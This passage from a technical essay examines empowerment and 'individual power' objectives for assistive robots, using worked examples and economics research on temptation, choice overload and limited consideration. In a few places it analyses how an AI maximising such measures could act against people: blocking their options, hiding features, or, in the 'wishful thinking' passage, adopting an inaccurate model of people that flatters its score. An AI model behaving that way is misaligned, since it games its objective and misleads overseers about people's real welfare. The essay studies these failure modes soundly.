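| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 bit | 0.06 bits | 0.94 bits |

Across users, effective empowerment is one bit in every row, although the success rate almost doubles. Only the goal-reflecting part grows with success.

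For a single choice, the bound that survived from the proof of Myers and colleagues' theorem makes this connection precise. The information that the person's action reveals about their wish, in nats, is at most β times their gain over a random action. Events can't reveal more about the wish than the action does, so the same bound applies to goal revelation. Goal-blind influence implies nothing about the gain, because someone who presses at random has plenty of this influence and gains nothing.

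In the two-room world, where the published inequality failed for zero-mean rewards, nearly all influence was goal-blind. Each choice of room carried about 0.69 nats, of which only about 0.000004 nats reflected what the person wanted.

The scrambled interface doesn't contradict this bound, because a Boltzmann-rational person knows what every button does. On the swapped interface they would press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. A person who keeps pressing the familiar button does worse than pressing at random, which succeeds 45% of the time, so their gain over random pressing is negative. A Boltzmann-rational person with positive β can't have a negative gain.

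The board of switches is harder to exclude. If a person keeps trying to enter a blocked room, their actions have no effect, so effective empowerment is zero with the rooms blocked and 2 bits with them open. For that person, a robot that maximised effective empowerment would open the rooms. But a Boltzmann-rational person facing blocked rooms picks one of the twelve actions at random, because all are equally useless for their goal. Each switch then flips with probability 1/12, and nothing changes with probability 5/12, which gives 2.62 bits per step and 7.85 bits over three steps. This is more than the maximum of 3.70 bits that any behaviour could produce with the rooms open. The robot blocks the rooms whatever the value of β, because it counts the person's random flipping as empowerment.

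*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* excludes this case through its assumption about rewards, not its model of how people choose. It assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, which means people care about the settings of the board as well as the rooms. The four goals in the counterexample violate that assumption because they ignore the board.

### Measuring attainment directly

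If only success can support a guarantee about attainment, a robot could aim for success itself, across many possible goals. Heitzig and Potham propose this, using a measure called individual power that they derive from axioms, as welfare economists do. Jobst Heitzig co-wrote both papers.

They first require capability to depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, to be 1 when the person has already attained the goal, and to be 0 exactly when the goal is unreachable. It must also be computable from the capabilities one step later, and it must rise whenever prospects improve. They borrow a further condition from expected utility theory: when two situations share a possible next state, that state's capability must not affect which situation ranks higher.

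These axioms allow many formulas, all of which transform the capabilities, average them, and then transform the result. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest, a plain average multiplied by a discount factor γ_h for each step of delay, and call this a pragmatic choice. Capability is then a discounted probability of attaining the goal.

The axioms for combining capabilities into individual power do more of the work. Four of them together imply that the measure must be an increasing function of a sum, with one term for each goal:

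- Only the capabilities count, not which goal each belongs to.
- Raising any capability raises power, and small changes have small effects.
- If a goal is equally attainable in two states, it doesn't affect which state ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

A fifth axiom favours reliability by requiring power to rise when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Choosing between two certain outcomes therefore counts as more power than choosing between two coin tosses. A sixth requires that delaying every goal equally leaves all rankings the same. Each term must then be a power C^ζ, and the fifth axiom makes ζ greater than 1. The last axiom makes power add up across unconnected situations, which requires the logarithm. For example, someone who can choose freely among two lamps in one room and three in another has 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits,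 the base-2 logarithm of the six combinations.

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. They argue for this partly by comparing a person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs with a person who faces k equally likely outcomes and has no control. The first has a power of log₂ k, and setting ζ = 2 gives the second a power of −log₂ k. This makes the scale symmetric, but symmetry is little evidence of how much people value reliability.

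The link between individual power and reward depends on the exponent ζ. When ζ = 1, there is no discounting, and all goals are equally likely and worth 1, the person's average reward is 2^I/N. Raising individual power then raises average reward by definition, and individual power is a version of average optimal value with a realistic chooser instead of a perfect one. But the reliability axiom rules out ζ = 1. For larger ζ, 2^I/N is only a lower bound on the average success rate, and it can rise while that rate falls.

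The earlier interfaces X and Y show the effect. X never delivers C, while Y delivers any intended outcome 70% of the time. For ζ = 1, Y has more individual power, 1.07 bits against 1 bit. For ζ = 2, Y has 0.56 bits and X still has 1, so X ranks higher, as it does under channel capacity. The ranking switches at ζ ≈ 1.14. A designer who picks ζ = 2 is judging it worse for everyone to fail 30% of the time than for a third of people to fail every time.

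### When capacity does set a floor

Heitzig and Potham also compare individual power with empowerment in their Proposition 3. It covers a single choice where each possible outcome is one goal and the person always picks the best action for their goal. In this case, individual power is at least as large as channel capacity when ζ = 1.

To prove that capacity can't exceed individual power, let m(s) be the highest probability with which any action produces outcome s, and let Z be the sum of m(s) over all outcomes. Individual power is then log₂ Z. Dividing each m(s) by Z gives a probability distribution q. No action produces s with a probability above m(s) = Z × q(s), so no action's outcome distribution diverges from q by more than log₂ Z. Every reference distribution has a maximum divergence of this kind, and capacity is the smallest of these maximums, so it is at most log₂ Z.

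Rearranged, this is a guarantee of the kind that Myers and colleagues were looking for, though with capacity in place of effective empowerment. With k outcomes that are equally likely to be the person's goal,

average success rate ≥ 2^capacity / k

For X, the floor equals the success rate of 2/3. For Y, capacity is 0.404 bits and the floor is 44%, well below the actual success rate of 70%. The floor holds for both interfaces, but it is higher for X even though Y has the higher success rate.

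Channel capacity limits the average success rate to a range but doesn't determine it. With sixteen outcomes and one bit of capacity, a perfect chooser succeeds between 12.5% and 49% of the time on average. The rate is 12.5% if the chooser can reach only two of the outcomes, each with certainty. It reaches 49%, the ceiling from Fano's inequality, if the chooser has sixteen noisy buttons, one for each outcome.

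The premises of Proposition 3 exclude both counterexamples. Its goals cover every outcome, so there is no useless board, and a fully rational person is not confused by a scrambled interface. The proof leaves out the discount for the one step it takes to reach an outcome. Including it lowers individual power slightly. For example, if a person can reach either of two outcomes with certainty and γ_h = 0.99, individual power is 0.986 bits and capacity is 1 bit. For ζ above 1, the result compares individual power with a reduced version of capacity, which subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known.

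The inequality fails for people who make mistakes. On the working panel, capacity stays at one bit however badly the person chooses, but capability falls. At β = 1, each goal has a capability of 0.73, so individual power for ζ = 1 is 0.55 bits. At β = 0, that power is zero. The floor computed from capacity is a success rate of 100%, but the person succeeds 73% of the time at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0.

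### What the robot has to know

Individual power accounts for mistakes only through the robot's model of how the person would pursue each goal, so if the model is wrong, the score is too. On the scrambled interface, a robot that correctly expects people to press the familiar button calculates a capability of zero and avoids the swap. A robot that expects them to know about the new wiring calculates 0.9 and finds no reason to avoid it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state the same limit for their chain, whose floor applies to the modelled person, and to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

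Heitzig and Potham sketch a model that mixes habit with Boltzmann-rational choice. An earlier version of their proposal, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also had the robot assume that people expect the worst action the robot has not ruled out. They said they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make binding commitments, not for realism. A model chosen for its effect on the robot may produce good behaviour, but the capabilities calculated from it are no longer estimates of what real people can attain.

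Both versions warn that training could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the robot's model of the world is convenient but inaccurate, particularly about how people behave. A robot scored on how much power people have gets a higher score if its model predicts that they usually succeed. Measuring how often people actually succeed would reveal the error, but only for goals they pursue, since nobody can observe whether they would have achieved the others.

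The list of goals matters just as much. With the four rooms as goals, individual power is 2 bits when the rooms are open and minus infinity when they are blocked, so the robot opens them. If the list instead contains every possible final state, including every setting of the board, the same formula gives a perfect chooser 6 bits with the rooms blocked and 2.32 bits with them open. The robot then blocks the rooms, as a capacity maximiser would.

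Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can distort the measure if it splits some goals into many more variants than others. Their 2026 appendix suggests treating each state as a possible goal instead of using a separate list, at least when every state has a single history leading to it. In 2025 they had rejected a similar choice, using single final states as goals, because such goals were too specific and too sensitive to refinements of the world model. The examples of the board and the ten cups of tea both support the earlier judgement.

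They expect designers to draw the list from what language models have learned about common human goals, which requires statistics about people in general but no data about the individual. They also suggest weighting the sum over goals and having the robot update the weights as it learns what a person wants. The weighted version needs a prior over goals, as average optimal value does, and a model of how people behave.

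## When the person chooses with random error

The rule that more options never hurt applies to a person who always chooses the best one. A Boltzmann-rational person is only mildly imperfect, since they know what every option does and choose better options more often than worse ones, but an extra option can still lower their reward. As before, calculations without a named source are illustrative.

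### Eleven buttons

A person with β = 2 has two buttons, one worth 1 and one worth 0. Boltzmann choice gives the good button a weight of e² = 7.39 and the other a weight of e⁰ = 1. The person presses the good button with probability 7.39/8.39, so their expected reward is 0.88. A robot then adds nine more worthless buttons, each with a weight of 1. The probability of pressing the good button drops to 7.39/17.39, and the expected reward drops to 0.42.

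The attainable set has only grown, and the person has no bias towards the new buttons. They press each worthless button less than 6% of the time, but there are ten, so they press a worthless one 58% of the time.

The change raises both measures of empowerment. Capacity rises from 1 bit to 3.46 bits. Effective empowerment rises from 0.53 bits to 2.89 bits, because each wrong press now has its own outcome and counts as influence.

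Adding the nine buttons can help if the robot doesn't know which button the person wants. Suppose the favourite is equally likely to be any of the eleven. With two buttons on offer, the favourite is among them with probability 2/11, so the average reward is 2/11 × 0.88 = 0.16. With all eleven, it is 0.42. More generally, if the original two include the favourite with probability s, adding the other nine changes the average reward from 0.88s to 0.42. This helps if s is below about 48% and hurts if it is above.

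The gain under the uniform prior is an instance of a general result. If every option has one certain outcome and the prior is symmetric, a larger menu never lowers a Boltzmann-rational person's average reward. To prove this, take any menu and remove one option at random. Let p(j) be the probability of choosing option j from the full menu, v(j) its value, and m the expected reward. Removing j changes the expected reward by

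p(j) × (m − v(j)) / (1 − p(j))

Without the denominator, these changes would sum to zero over all options, because m is the average value weighted by p. The denominator enlarges the changes most for the options with the highest p, which are the best ones, and removing those lowers the reward. The average change is therefore zero or negative. Under a symmetric prior, all menus of the same size have the same average reward, so a smaller menu can't have a higher average than a larger one. This also covers swaps, such as replacing two outcomes with four different ones.

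So the guarantee still holds on average when the person chooses with random error, unless the options already available are more likely to be good than the added ones. This is often the case when someone has chosen the existing options carefully.

### The condition for an added option to help

Let Z be the sum of the weights e^(βv) on the current menu, and m the person's current expected reward. A new option worth v gets chosen with probability q = e^(βv)/(Z + e^(βv)). Boltzmann choice keeps the relative odds of the old options the same, so when the person picks one of those, they still get m on average. The new expected reward is

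(1 − q)m + qv = m + q(v − m)

The option helps exactly when v > m, meaning it is worth more than what the person gets on average now, mistakes included. It can therefore help without beating the best option.

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which a planner removes options. It notes that removing an option helps people for whom it was the worst and harms those for whom it was the best. For people who rank it in between, removal can help or harm, and the condition above determines which. Removal helps if the option is worth less than m.

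Adding a mediocre option can lower a person's average reward more than adding a terrible one, because people choose the mediocre option more often. If someone with β = 2 has a single option worth 1, adding one worth 0.36 lowers their average reward by 0.14. Adding one worth 0 lowers it by 0.12, and adding one worth −1 lowers it by only 0.04. An option worth d less than m reduces the average reward by at most d/(1 + e^(βd)), since Z is at least e^(βm). This bound is at most about 0.28/β for any d, so no single added option can reduce the average reward by more than that.

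A limited guarantee also holds when many options are added at once. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities and averaging gives ln Z = βm + H, where m is the person's average value and H is the entropy of the choice in nats. H is at most ln n for n options, and ln Z is at least β times the best value, so m is always within (ln n)/β of the best value. If enlarging the menu to n options raises the best value by at least (ln n)/β, the person's average value can't fall. With eleven options the required rise is 0.24 at β = 10, but 1.2 at β = 2, which is impossible when all values lie between 0 and 1.

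When the new option's value is uncertain, the person gains on average only if the average of q(v − m) is positive. This can happen even if the option's average value is below m, because the person picks it more often when it is good. Suppose someone has one option worth 0.6, and the new one is worth 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. A perfect chooser gains on average for any r above zero. Someone who chooses at random gains only if r exceeds 60%, and someone with β = 2 gains only if r exceeds about 33%.

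### What an assistant would need to know

To check the condition, an assistant has to compare the new option's value with the person's current average. It can sometimes do this from past choices. Suppose it has watched one person choose many times from the same menu. Under the Boltzmann rule, ln p(j) equals βv(j) minus a constant, so an option is worth less than average exactly when its frequency is below 2^(−H), with H now in bits. In the eleven-button example, H is 2.89 bits and the threshold is 13%. The person presses each worthless button 5.8% of the time, so the assistant can tell that removing one would help, without knowing β or any reward.

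This test is a form of reward inference, because it infers what people value from their choices. It is also easily wrong. If the assistant pools data from many users, an option that 5% of people want and always choose correctly looks like a common mistake. A fire exit fails the test because people rarely use it, even though they sometimes need it badly. A new option has no history of choices to test.

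Population data on each option may not show how well people will do when they choose for themselves. Manski and Sheshinski recall a result about two treatments that each either succeed or fail for a given person. If each treatment would succeed for half the population, letting people choose between them could lead to success for anywhere from none of them to all of them. The outcome depends on whether the same people benefit from both treatments and on how well people choose, neither of which can be determined from the two success rates.

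Even full knowledge of preferences isn't enough without β. In a numerical example by Manski and Sheshinski, three people live at positions −0.5, 1 and 2 on a line, and a planner can open stores at 0.5, 1 and 1.6. Each person's utility is minus the squared distance to the store they choose. Recalculating from these positions gives the following best sets:

| Rationality coefficient β | Stores that maximise average utility |
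|---|---|
| Below about 0.16 | Middle |
| About 0.16 to 0.28 | Left and middle |
| About 0.28 to 2.4 | Left and right |
| Above about 2.4 | All three |

The paper reports different sets and thresholds, but it also concludes that the best menu doesn't simply grow as people become more rational. Here the planner closes the middle store at one level of β and reopens it at a higher one.

### How many options to offer

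Because individual power takes mistakes into account, a robot that maximises it may stop adding options. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that picks the number k of options for a Boltzmann-rational person, where each option achieves a different goal. Each goal has a capability of e^β/(e^β + k − 1), and individual power peaks at

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

For β = 2 and Heitzig and Potham's suggested ζ = 2, this is 6.4, and the best whole number of options is 6. They present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people. A robot that maximises capacity would instead offer as many options as it could.

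However, the limit comes from the preference for reliability, not from mistakes alone. Without that preference (ζ = 1), the formula has no finite maximum. If a person wants one of a hundred equally likely goals and the robot offers six, they succeed 3.6% of the time, because the six usually don't include the goal. If the robot offers all hundred, they succeed 6.9% of the time.

### Mistakes or unseen tastes

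All these losses assume that the randomness comes from mistakes. In Manski and Sheshinski's interpretation of the Boltzmann formula, people misjudge the value of each option by a random amount and then pick the one that seems best. Economists also use the formula for people who choose perfectly but whose tastes a researcher can only partly observe. The random term is then part of the person's real reward, and an extra option can't hurt them.

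On this second reading, average reward equals (ln Z)/β plus a constant. In the eleven-button example, it rises by 0.36 when the nine buttons appear, whereas on the first reading it falls by 0.46. The choice frequencies are the same on both readings, so no amount of data on button presses can show which is correct. For some behaviour, each reading may be partly right. Manski and Sheshinski describe a model by Goldin and Reck in which people act as if departing from a default option made them worse off, and only part of that loss is real.

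### What Boltzmann choice leaves out

The formula counts options, so adding near-copies of an option can change its result a lot. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether near-copies also change people's choices, using an online grid in which participants chose a path around an obstacle. One group could go left or right by equally long paths, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same two paths plus two similar ones on the right. Boltzmann choice predicts that the share going left would drop to 23%, but it was 41%. The paper's own model, which gives less weight to paths that resemble each other, predicted 47.5%. The second group had 37 people, which is enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but not to show that the alternative is exact.

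If the ten worthless buttons seem alike, the person may treat them as one button, and their reward then stays near 0.88. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice would overestimate the harm from the extra worthless buttons. It could also overestimate the benefit of copying a good button. If the panel has one worthless button, having ten copies of the button worth 1 instead of one raises the predicted success rate from 88% to 99%, although the person may find the panel no easier to use.

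*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes a different remedy, in which the person samples options from a prior and accepts or rejects each one. Splitting an option into variants divides its prior weight among them, so the split changes neither the choice nor the effort it takes. But a modeller now has to know the person's prior over options.

When similar options compete mainly with each other, the condition v > m no longer applies. If adding an option makes no old option more likely to be chosen, the new option helps exactly when it is worth more than the average value of the choices it displaces. Under Boltzmann choice, that average is m. A new path on the right mostly displaces the old path on the right, so if the two are about equally good, adding the new one makes little difference.

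The formula also needs a known and constant β. Manski and Sheshinski allow people's accuracy to vary with the menu and think it may fall as the menu grows, because judging more options takes more effort. Suppose someone with β = 2 has buttons worth 1 and 0, and a robot adds another worth 1. Their expected reward rises from 0.88 to 0.94 if β stays at 2, but falls to 0.84 if the extra button lowers β to 1, even though the new button is as good as the best old one.

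For a fixed menu, raising β (making choices less random) never lowers a Boltzmann-rational person's expected reward. Manski and Sheshinski prove that expected reward rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards the person obtains. Labeling buttons more clearly could therefore help the person even when adding buttons would lower their expected reward. Heitzig and Potham note that if β depends on the state, their robot has a reason to seek states where people choose more accurately.

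The model also leaves out people who are wrong about what the buttons do, as on the panel with the swapped wires. *Human irrationality* (2021) lists errors in other parts of a person's planning, such as caring only about immediate reward or judging a course of events by its best moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that the Boltzmann model is convenient but argues that noise can't account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

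### Other models of imperfect choice

Several models can match the same behaviour on the two-button panel, where the person succeeds 88% of the time, and still disagree about the larger panel:

| Model | Expected reward with eleven buttons | Does a larger attainable set guarantee no loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice with β fixed at 2 | 0.42 | No |
| Best button 76% of the time, otherwise a random one | 0.78 | No, but the loss is at most 0.24 |
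| Average reward a fixed 0.12 below the best | 0.88 | Yes |

The last row is one version of satisficing, or settling for a good enough result. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models a satisficing person as someone whose expected reward falls short of the best by a fixed error ε. The highest-entropy choice distribution with that shortfall is the Boltzmann distribution for some β, and the paper concludes that the two models are equivalent.

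That equivalence holds for one menu at a time, so an experiment with a single menu can't distinguish a person with a fixed ε from one with a fixed β. To keep the shortfall at 0.12 when the panel grows from two buttons to eleven, β has to rise from 2 to 4.3. Extra options never hurt a person with a fixed ε, because the best option can't get worse, but they can hurt a person with a fixed β.

In another version, the person looks through the options in order and takes the first one that meets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the options are worth 0.6 and 0.9, they take the second. Putting an option worth 0.7 at the front lowers their reward by 0.2. But if at least one of the original options meets the threshold, adding more never leaves them below it. Manski and Sheshinski prove a similar limit for people who misjudge every option by at most δ. These people always choose an option within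 2δ of the best, so a larger menu can't lower their reward by more than 2δ.

In models of limited search, inspecting options takes effort, and the person does it before choosing. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) compares two kinds of searcher. One has probabilities for what each box contains and maximises expected reward. An extra box can't hurt this searcher, who can ignore it. The other guards against the worst case, in which only one box holds a prize. An extra box adds another place where the prize could be, which makes this searcher more likely to give up before opening any. So the guarantee covers only the first searcher.

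People may also overlook some options entirely. In *Filtering Down to Size* (2023), a person first narrows the menu to a consideration set and then chooses from it. In this theory and related ones, whether a larger menu is safe depends on how the consideration set can change. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) assumes that each consumer has a fixed set of options they would consider if available, and shows how to calculate the effects of adding or removing options without identifying that set. Under this assumption, if people choose the best option they consider, a new option cannot make them worse off, because it never stops them from considering an old one.

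Limited attention removes that protection. Someone who notices two buttons at random and picks the better one always succeeds on the two-button panel, but only 2/11 of the time on the larger one. It is not safe to assume that people consider a fixed set of options, because in the experiment in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), how much people limited their consideration depended on the alternatives and the size of the menu. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) analyzes insurance choices and concludes that a smaller menu can make people better off if it leads them to consider more of it.

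### Does empowerment need a model of human error?

Critics argue that people's mistakes bring back the problem empowerment was meant to avoid, which is inferring what people want. A fence at the top of the stairs takes away the option of jumping down. An assistant that models people as perfectly rational would assign the fence no benefit, because such people don't fall by accident. To value the fence, the assistant needs a model of human error, and separating errors from wishes is much of what makes reward inference hard.

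Defenders reply that a fall can kill or disable a child, which removes far more empowerment than the fence does. On this view, the assistant should calculate the child's empowerment using its own, more accurate model of the world, not the child's. It would then put up the fence without modelling the child's irrationality.

The reply accounts for the consequences of a fall but not its probability. Suppose a child can reach ten places safely, and removing the fence from a staircase adds a fall as an eleventh outcome. Capacity is 3.32 bits with the fence and 3.46 without it. If a child who falls has zero empowerment the next day, the fence preserves more empowerment on average when the chance of a fall exceeds 4%. That chance depends on how the child actually behaves, which does not affect capacity.

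But the critics' argument is too strong for this case, because accident records can supply the probability of a fall without a theory of what children want. The case of the eleven buttons is harder, because a record of presses doesn't show which presses were mistakes.

Myers and colleagues say that effective empowerment works without a model of the human, although their theorem assumes the human is Boltzmann-rational. A robot can measure the rise in empowerment from 0.53 to 2.89 bits without a model of the person's errors, but it needs such a model to find out that the person's reward has halved.

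Heitzig and Potham give their robot a model of how people would pursue each goal, which they distinguish from forming beliefs about which goal a person actually has. The two are different, but the model is the hardest part of goal inference. A robot that has it could add a prior over goals and use Bayes's rule to infer a person's goal from their actions.

In return, the robot can respond to mistakes that capacity doesn't measure. Heitzig and Potham describe a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If each step of delay multiplies capability by 0.99, obeying at once gives a capability of 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, and asking twice gives slightly less than that. A robot that maximised capacity would have no reason to ask.

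A wrong model of the person can cancel such gains. With ζ = 2, a robot that assumes β = 5 offers 147 options. If β is actually 2, the person picks the option they want only 5% of the time, and their individual power is −1.55 bits. If the robot had used the correct β, it would have offered six options, and the person's power would have been 1.09 bits.

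## Systematic failures of choice in real people

A Boltzmann-rational person makes errors but knows every option, chooses without effort and wants the same things whatever options are available. All three assumptions often fail for real people, and the proof that a larger attainable set cannot hurt depends on each of them. Calculations without a named source are illustrative, as before.

### Temptation

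The proof assumes that an option the person turns down has no effect on them. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, drop this assumption. In their example, a woman prefers in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch, but by lunchtime she craves a hamburger. If both are on the menu, she may order the vegetarian dish and still be worse off than at a restaurant that serves no hamburgers, because resisting costs her something. They give the value of a menu A as

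U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u(x) is what dish x is worth to her when it is the only one available, and v(x) is how strongly it tempts her at lunchtime. She orders the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting dish minus the v of the dish she orders.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A third dish, grilled fish, has u = 9 and v = 2.

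| Menu | She orders | Cost of resisting | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Vegetarian | 0 | 10 |
| Hamburger | Hamburger | 0 | 4 |
| Vegetarian, hamburger | Vegetarian | 3 | 7 |
| Vegetarian, fish | Fish | 0 | 9 |
| Vegetarian, hamburger, fish | Fish | 1 | 8 |

Adding the hamburger to the vegetarian menu lowers the menu's value from 10 to 7, although she never eats one. If the hamburger's temptation value v rises above 6, she gives in and the menu is worth 4. Adding fish lowers the value of the vegetarian menu but raises the value of the menu with the hamburger, where it serves as a compromise. An assistant therefore can't tell whether an added option helps her without knowing what else is on the menu.

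Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from four axioms. Three of them extend standard conditions of expected utility theory to menus. The fourth, set betweenness, concerns someone who likes menu A at least as much as menu B. For this person, the combined menu must be no better than A and no worse than B. Someone who never feels temptation finds the combined menu exactly as good as A. (The axiom also excludes Kreps's diner, who is unsure of their future tastes and likes fish and steak together better than either alone.)

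Set betweenness still guarantees that adding an option cannot hurt a person who would accept that option alone in exchange for their whole current menu. The fish alone is worth 9 and the menu of vegetarian dish and hamburger is worth 7, so adding the fish to that menu is safe. This condition resembles the one for Boltzmann choice, where an added option had to be worth more than the person now gets on average.

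Even this guarantee depends on Gul and Pesendorfer's assumption that only the most tempting option matters. They acknowledge that temptations could instead add up. Suppose a menu with only a vegetarian dish is worth 10, and that having to resist a hamburger lowers a menu's value by 3, chips by 2, and both by 5. Adding a hamburger then makes the menu worth 7, adding chips makes it worth 8, and adding both makes it worth 5, less than either smaller menu. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness excludes some behaviour that temptation can explain.

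None of the measures of empowerment includes the effort of resisting temptation. Adding the hamburger to the menu raises capacity from zero to one bit. She eats the same lunch as before, so a record of her meals shows no change and a measure of goal attainment shows no loss. Her choice of restaurant in the morning is the evidence that resisting takes effort.

Researchers can look for the same evidence in the field by offering people a way to restrict themselves. *Temptation and Self Control* (Dean, 2022) lists a 2006 experiment by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, as a classic example. They worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly selected clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings amount they had set. Of these clients, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account,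 including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

Higher savings don't prove higher reward, because locked money is no use in an emergency. But the clients who signed up chose to give up access to their own money, and they would have had no reason to do that if they believed more options never hurt. The 72% who declined are harder to interpret, because some may feel no temptation to spend and others may underestimate it.

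Offering the lock gives the client another option and takes none away, so the offer passes the inclusion test if the client can decline it without losing anything. But once the client has locked the account, an assistant that maximises capacity has a reason to unlock it, because the lock leaves fewer things the client can do with the money tomorrow.

### The effort of choosing

The proof also assumes that choosing is no burden. In a study from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper let customers of an expensive food shop taste unusual jams at a table. More people approached the table when it displayed 24 jams than when it displayed six. But 30% of those who came to the table when it had six jams bought one, compared with 3% when it had 24. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their satisfaction with the one they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people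 who chose from six.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, found no such effect on average. They combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They measured each effect as the difference between the small and large assortments in standard deviations, with positive numbers indicating choice overload. The mean effect was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. The effect was 0.77 in the jam study and 0.02 in a replication with 504 people in a German supermarket. After adjustment for other differences, the effect was 0.27 higher in published experiments than in unpublished ones.

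A mean of zero does not imply that the effect is always zero. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects between studies at 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between −0.66 and 0.70, which leaves room for substantial harm in some settings and substantial benefit in others. Some of the experiments in their data changed one condition while keeping the products the same:

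| Choice | Condition | Effect (positive = overload) |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Person already has an ideal in mind | −0.36 |
| Chocolates | Person has no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| Pencils | Pencils differ in one attribute | −0.12 |
| Pencils | Pencils differ in six attributes | 0.81 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| Chocolates | Time pressure | 1.21 |

The groups were small, with 21 people in each of the last two rows, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Across all the studies, Scheibehenne and colleagues confirmed that people with clear preferences or expertise benefit from more options. They found several conditions that may be necessary for overload, but none that is sufficient.

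Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, were more confident that such conditions can be identified. Their meta-analysis of 99 observations with 7,202 participants found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult (for example, because time is short), when people are unsure what they want, and when they are not really committed to choosing anything. Both meta-analyses find that the effect depends on the situation, so they conflict less than their reputations suggest. The dispute is mainly about whether anyone can yet predict when the effect will occur.

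Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) argue in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* that the usual experiments are likely to miss the effect. Researchers typically check whether more people decline to choose, or stay with a default, when the assortment is larger. But a larger assortment is also more likely to include something a person likes. Suppose that 12% of shoppers buy from a set of six jams, and that whether a person likes one jam is independent of whether they like another. With 24 jams, four times as many, 1 − 0.88⁴ = 40% should buy. If only 15% do, something has deterred most potential buyers, but under the usual test the rise from 12% looks like a benefit of variety.

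Dean and colleagues propose testing for choice overload by comparing the full set of options with every smaller set it contains. People with stable preferences should never take the default more often from the full set than from any of the smaller ones. In their experiment, the options were sums of numbers written out in words, and people chose from a default plus one, two or all twelve other options. On average, people took the default more often from the small sets than from the full one, so the usual comparison would have found no overload, but the stricter comparison did. Dean and colleagues deliberately picked a setting likely to produce overload, so their result is evidence about the tests, not about how common overload is. They also tested data from an earlier experiment with six lotteries and a clearly inferior default, and found no overload.

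The near-zero average effect raises doubts about the benefits of greater empowerment as well as its harms. The small assortments in the 2010 meta-analysis averaged seven options and the large ones 34. If each option is a distinct outcome, the larger assortments increased capacity by about 2.3 bits but brought no measurable average gain. The experiments probably understate the benefits of variety, because many researchers deliberately used unfamiliar products so that nobody could simply pick a favourite. The evidence better supports an assistant that adds easily compared options for people who know what they want than one that adds options for people who are undecided.

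### Options the person does not know about

An option can't help a person who doesn't know about it. Suppose a panel has four working buttons, each lighting a different lamp. Each user wants one of the lamps, with equal probability, but knows about only two of the buttons. Capacity is two bits, but users succeed only half the time because they press only the buttons they know. Heitzig and Potham's comparison gives a minimum success rate of 2^capacity/k, where k is the number of possible goals. That minimum would be 100% here, but it doesn't cover people who miss the best action for their goal.

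Replacing familiar options with unfamiliar ones is worse than only adding unfamiliar ones. If a software update removes one of two familiar commands and adds three that nobody has explained, capacity rises from one bit to two, but the success rate falls from 50% to 25% until people learn the new commands. Telling users about all four commands raises the success rate to 100% without changing capacity. An assistant that maximises capacity therefore has a reason to build hidden features but no reason to explain them.

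Effective empowerment does better in this case. As users learn about the other two buttons, their presses spread over all four, and the mutual information across users rises from one bit to two. Goal-attainment capability also rises, provided the robot's model of the person includes what the person knows.

The practical remedy is for the assistant to tell people what they can do, but this may also influence what they want and how they act.

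### Options that change what the person wants

The inequality V_K(R) ≤ V_K′(R) has the same reward R on both sides. Suppose someone values an evening of reading at 1 and an evening of video games at 0.3. An assistant buys them a games console. After a month they value reading at 0.6 and games at 0.8, and they play every evening. The value of their evenings has fallen from 1 to 0.3 under their old reward but risen from 0.6 to 0.8 under their new one.

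The larger set is still at least as good as the smaller one under the new reward, because the theorem applies to any fixed reward. Under the old reward, a perfect chooser loses at most 2δ if no outcome's reward has changed by more than δ, for the same reason as someone who misjudges every option by at most δ. In the example, δ is 0.5, so the limit is 1 and the actual loss is 0.7. The theorem doesn't determine which reward should count.

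Economists face the same question with temptation. In Robert Strotz's 1955 model, a person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, and the morning self may try to thwart the later one. Gul and Pesendorfer show that their own model predicts the same behaviour when temptation is so strong that the person always gives in. The models still disagree about whether removing a tempting option, such as a hamburger, helps, and the person's choices can't settle the disagreement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, removing it makes a single person with constant preferences clearly better off, whereas in Strotz's there are two selves, and removing an option never makes both better off.

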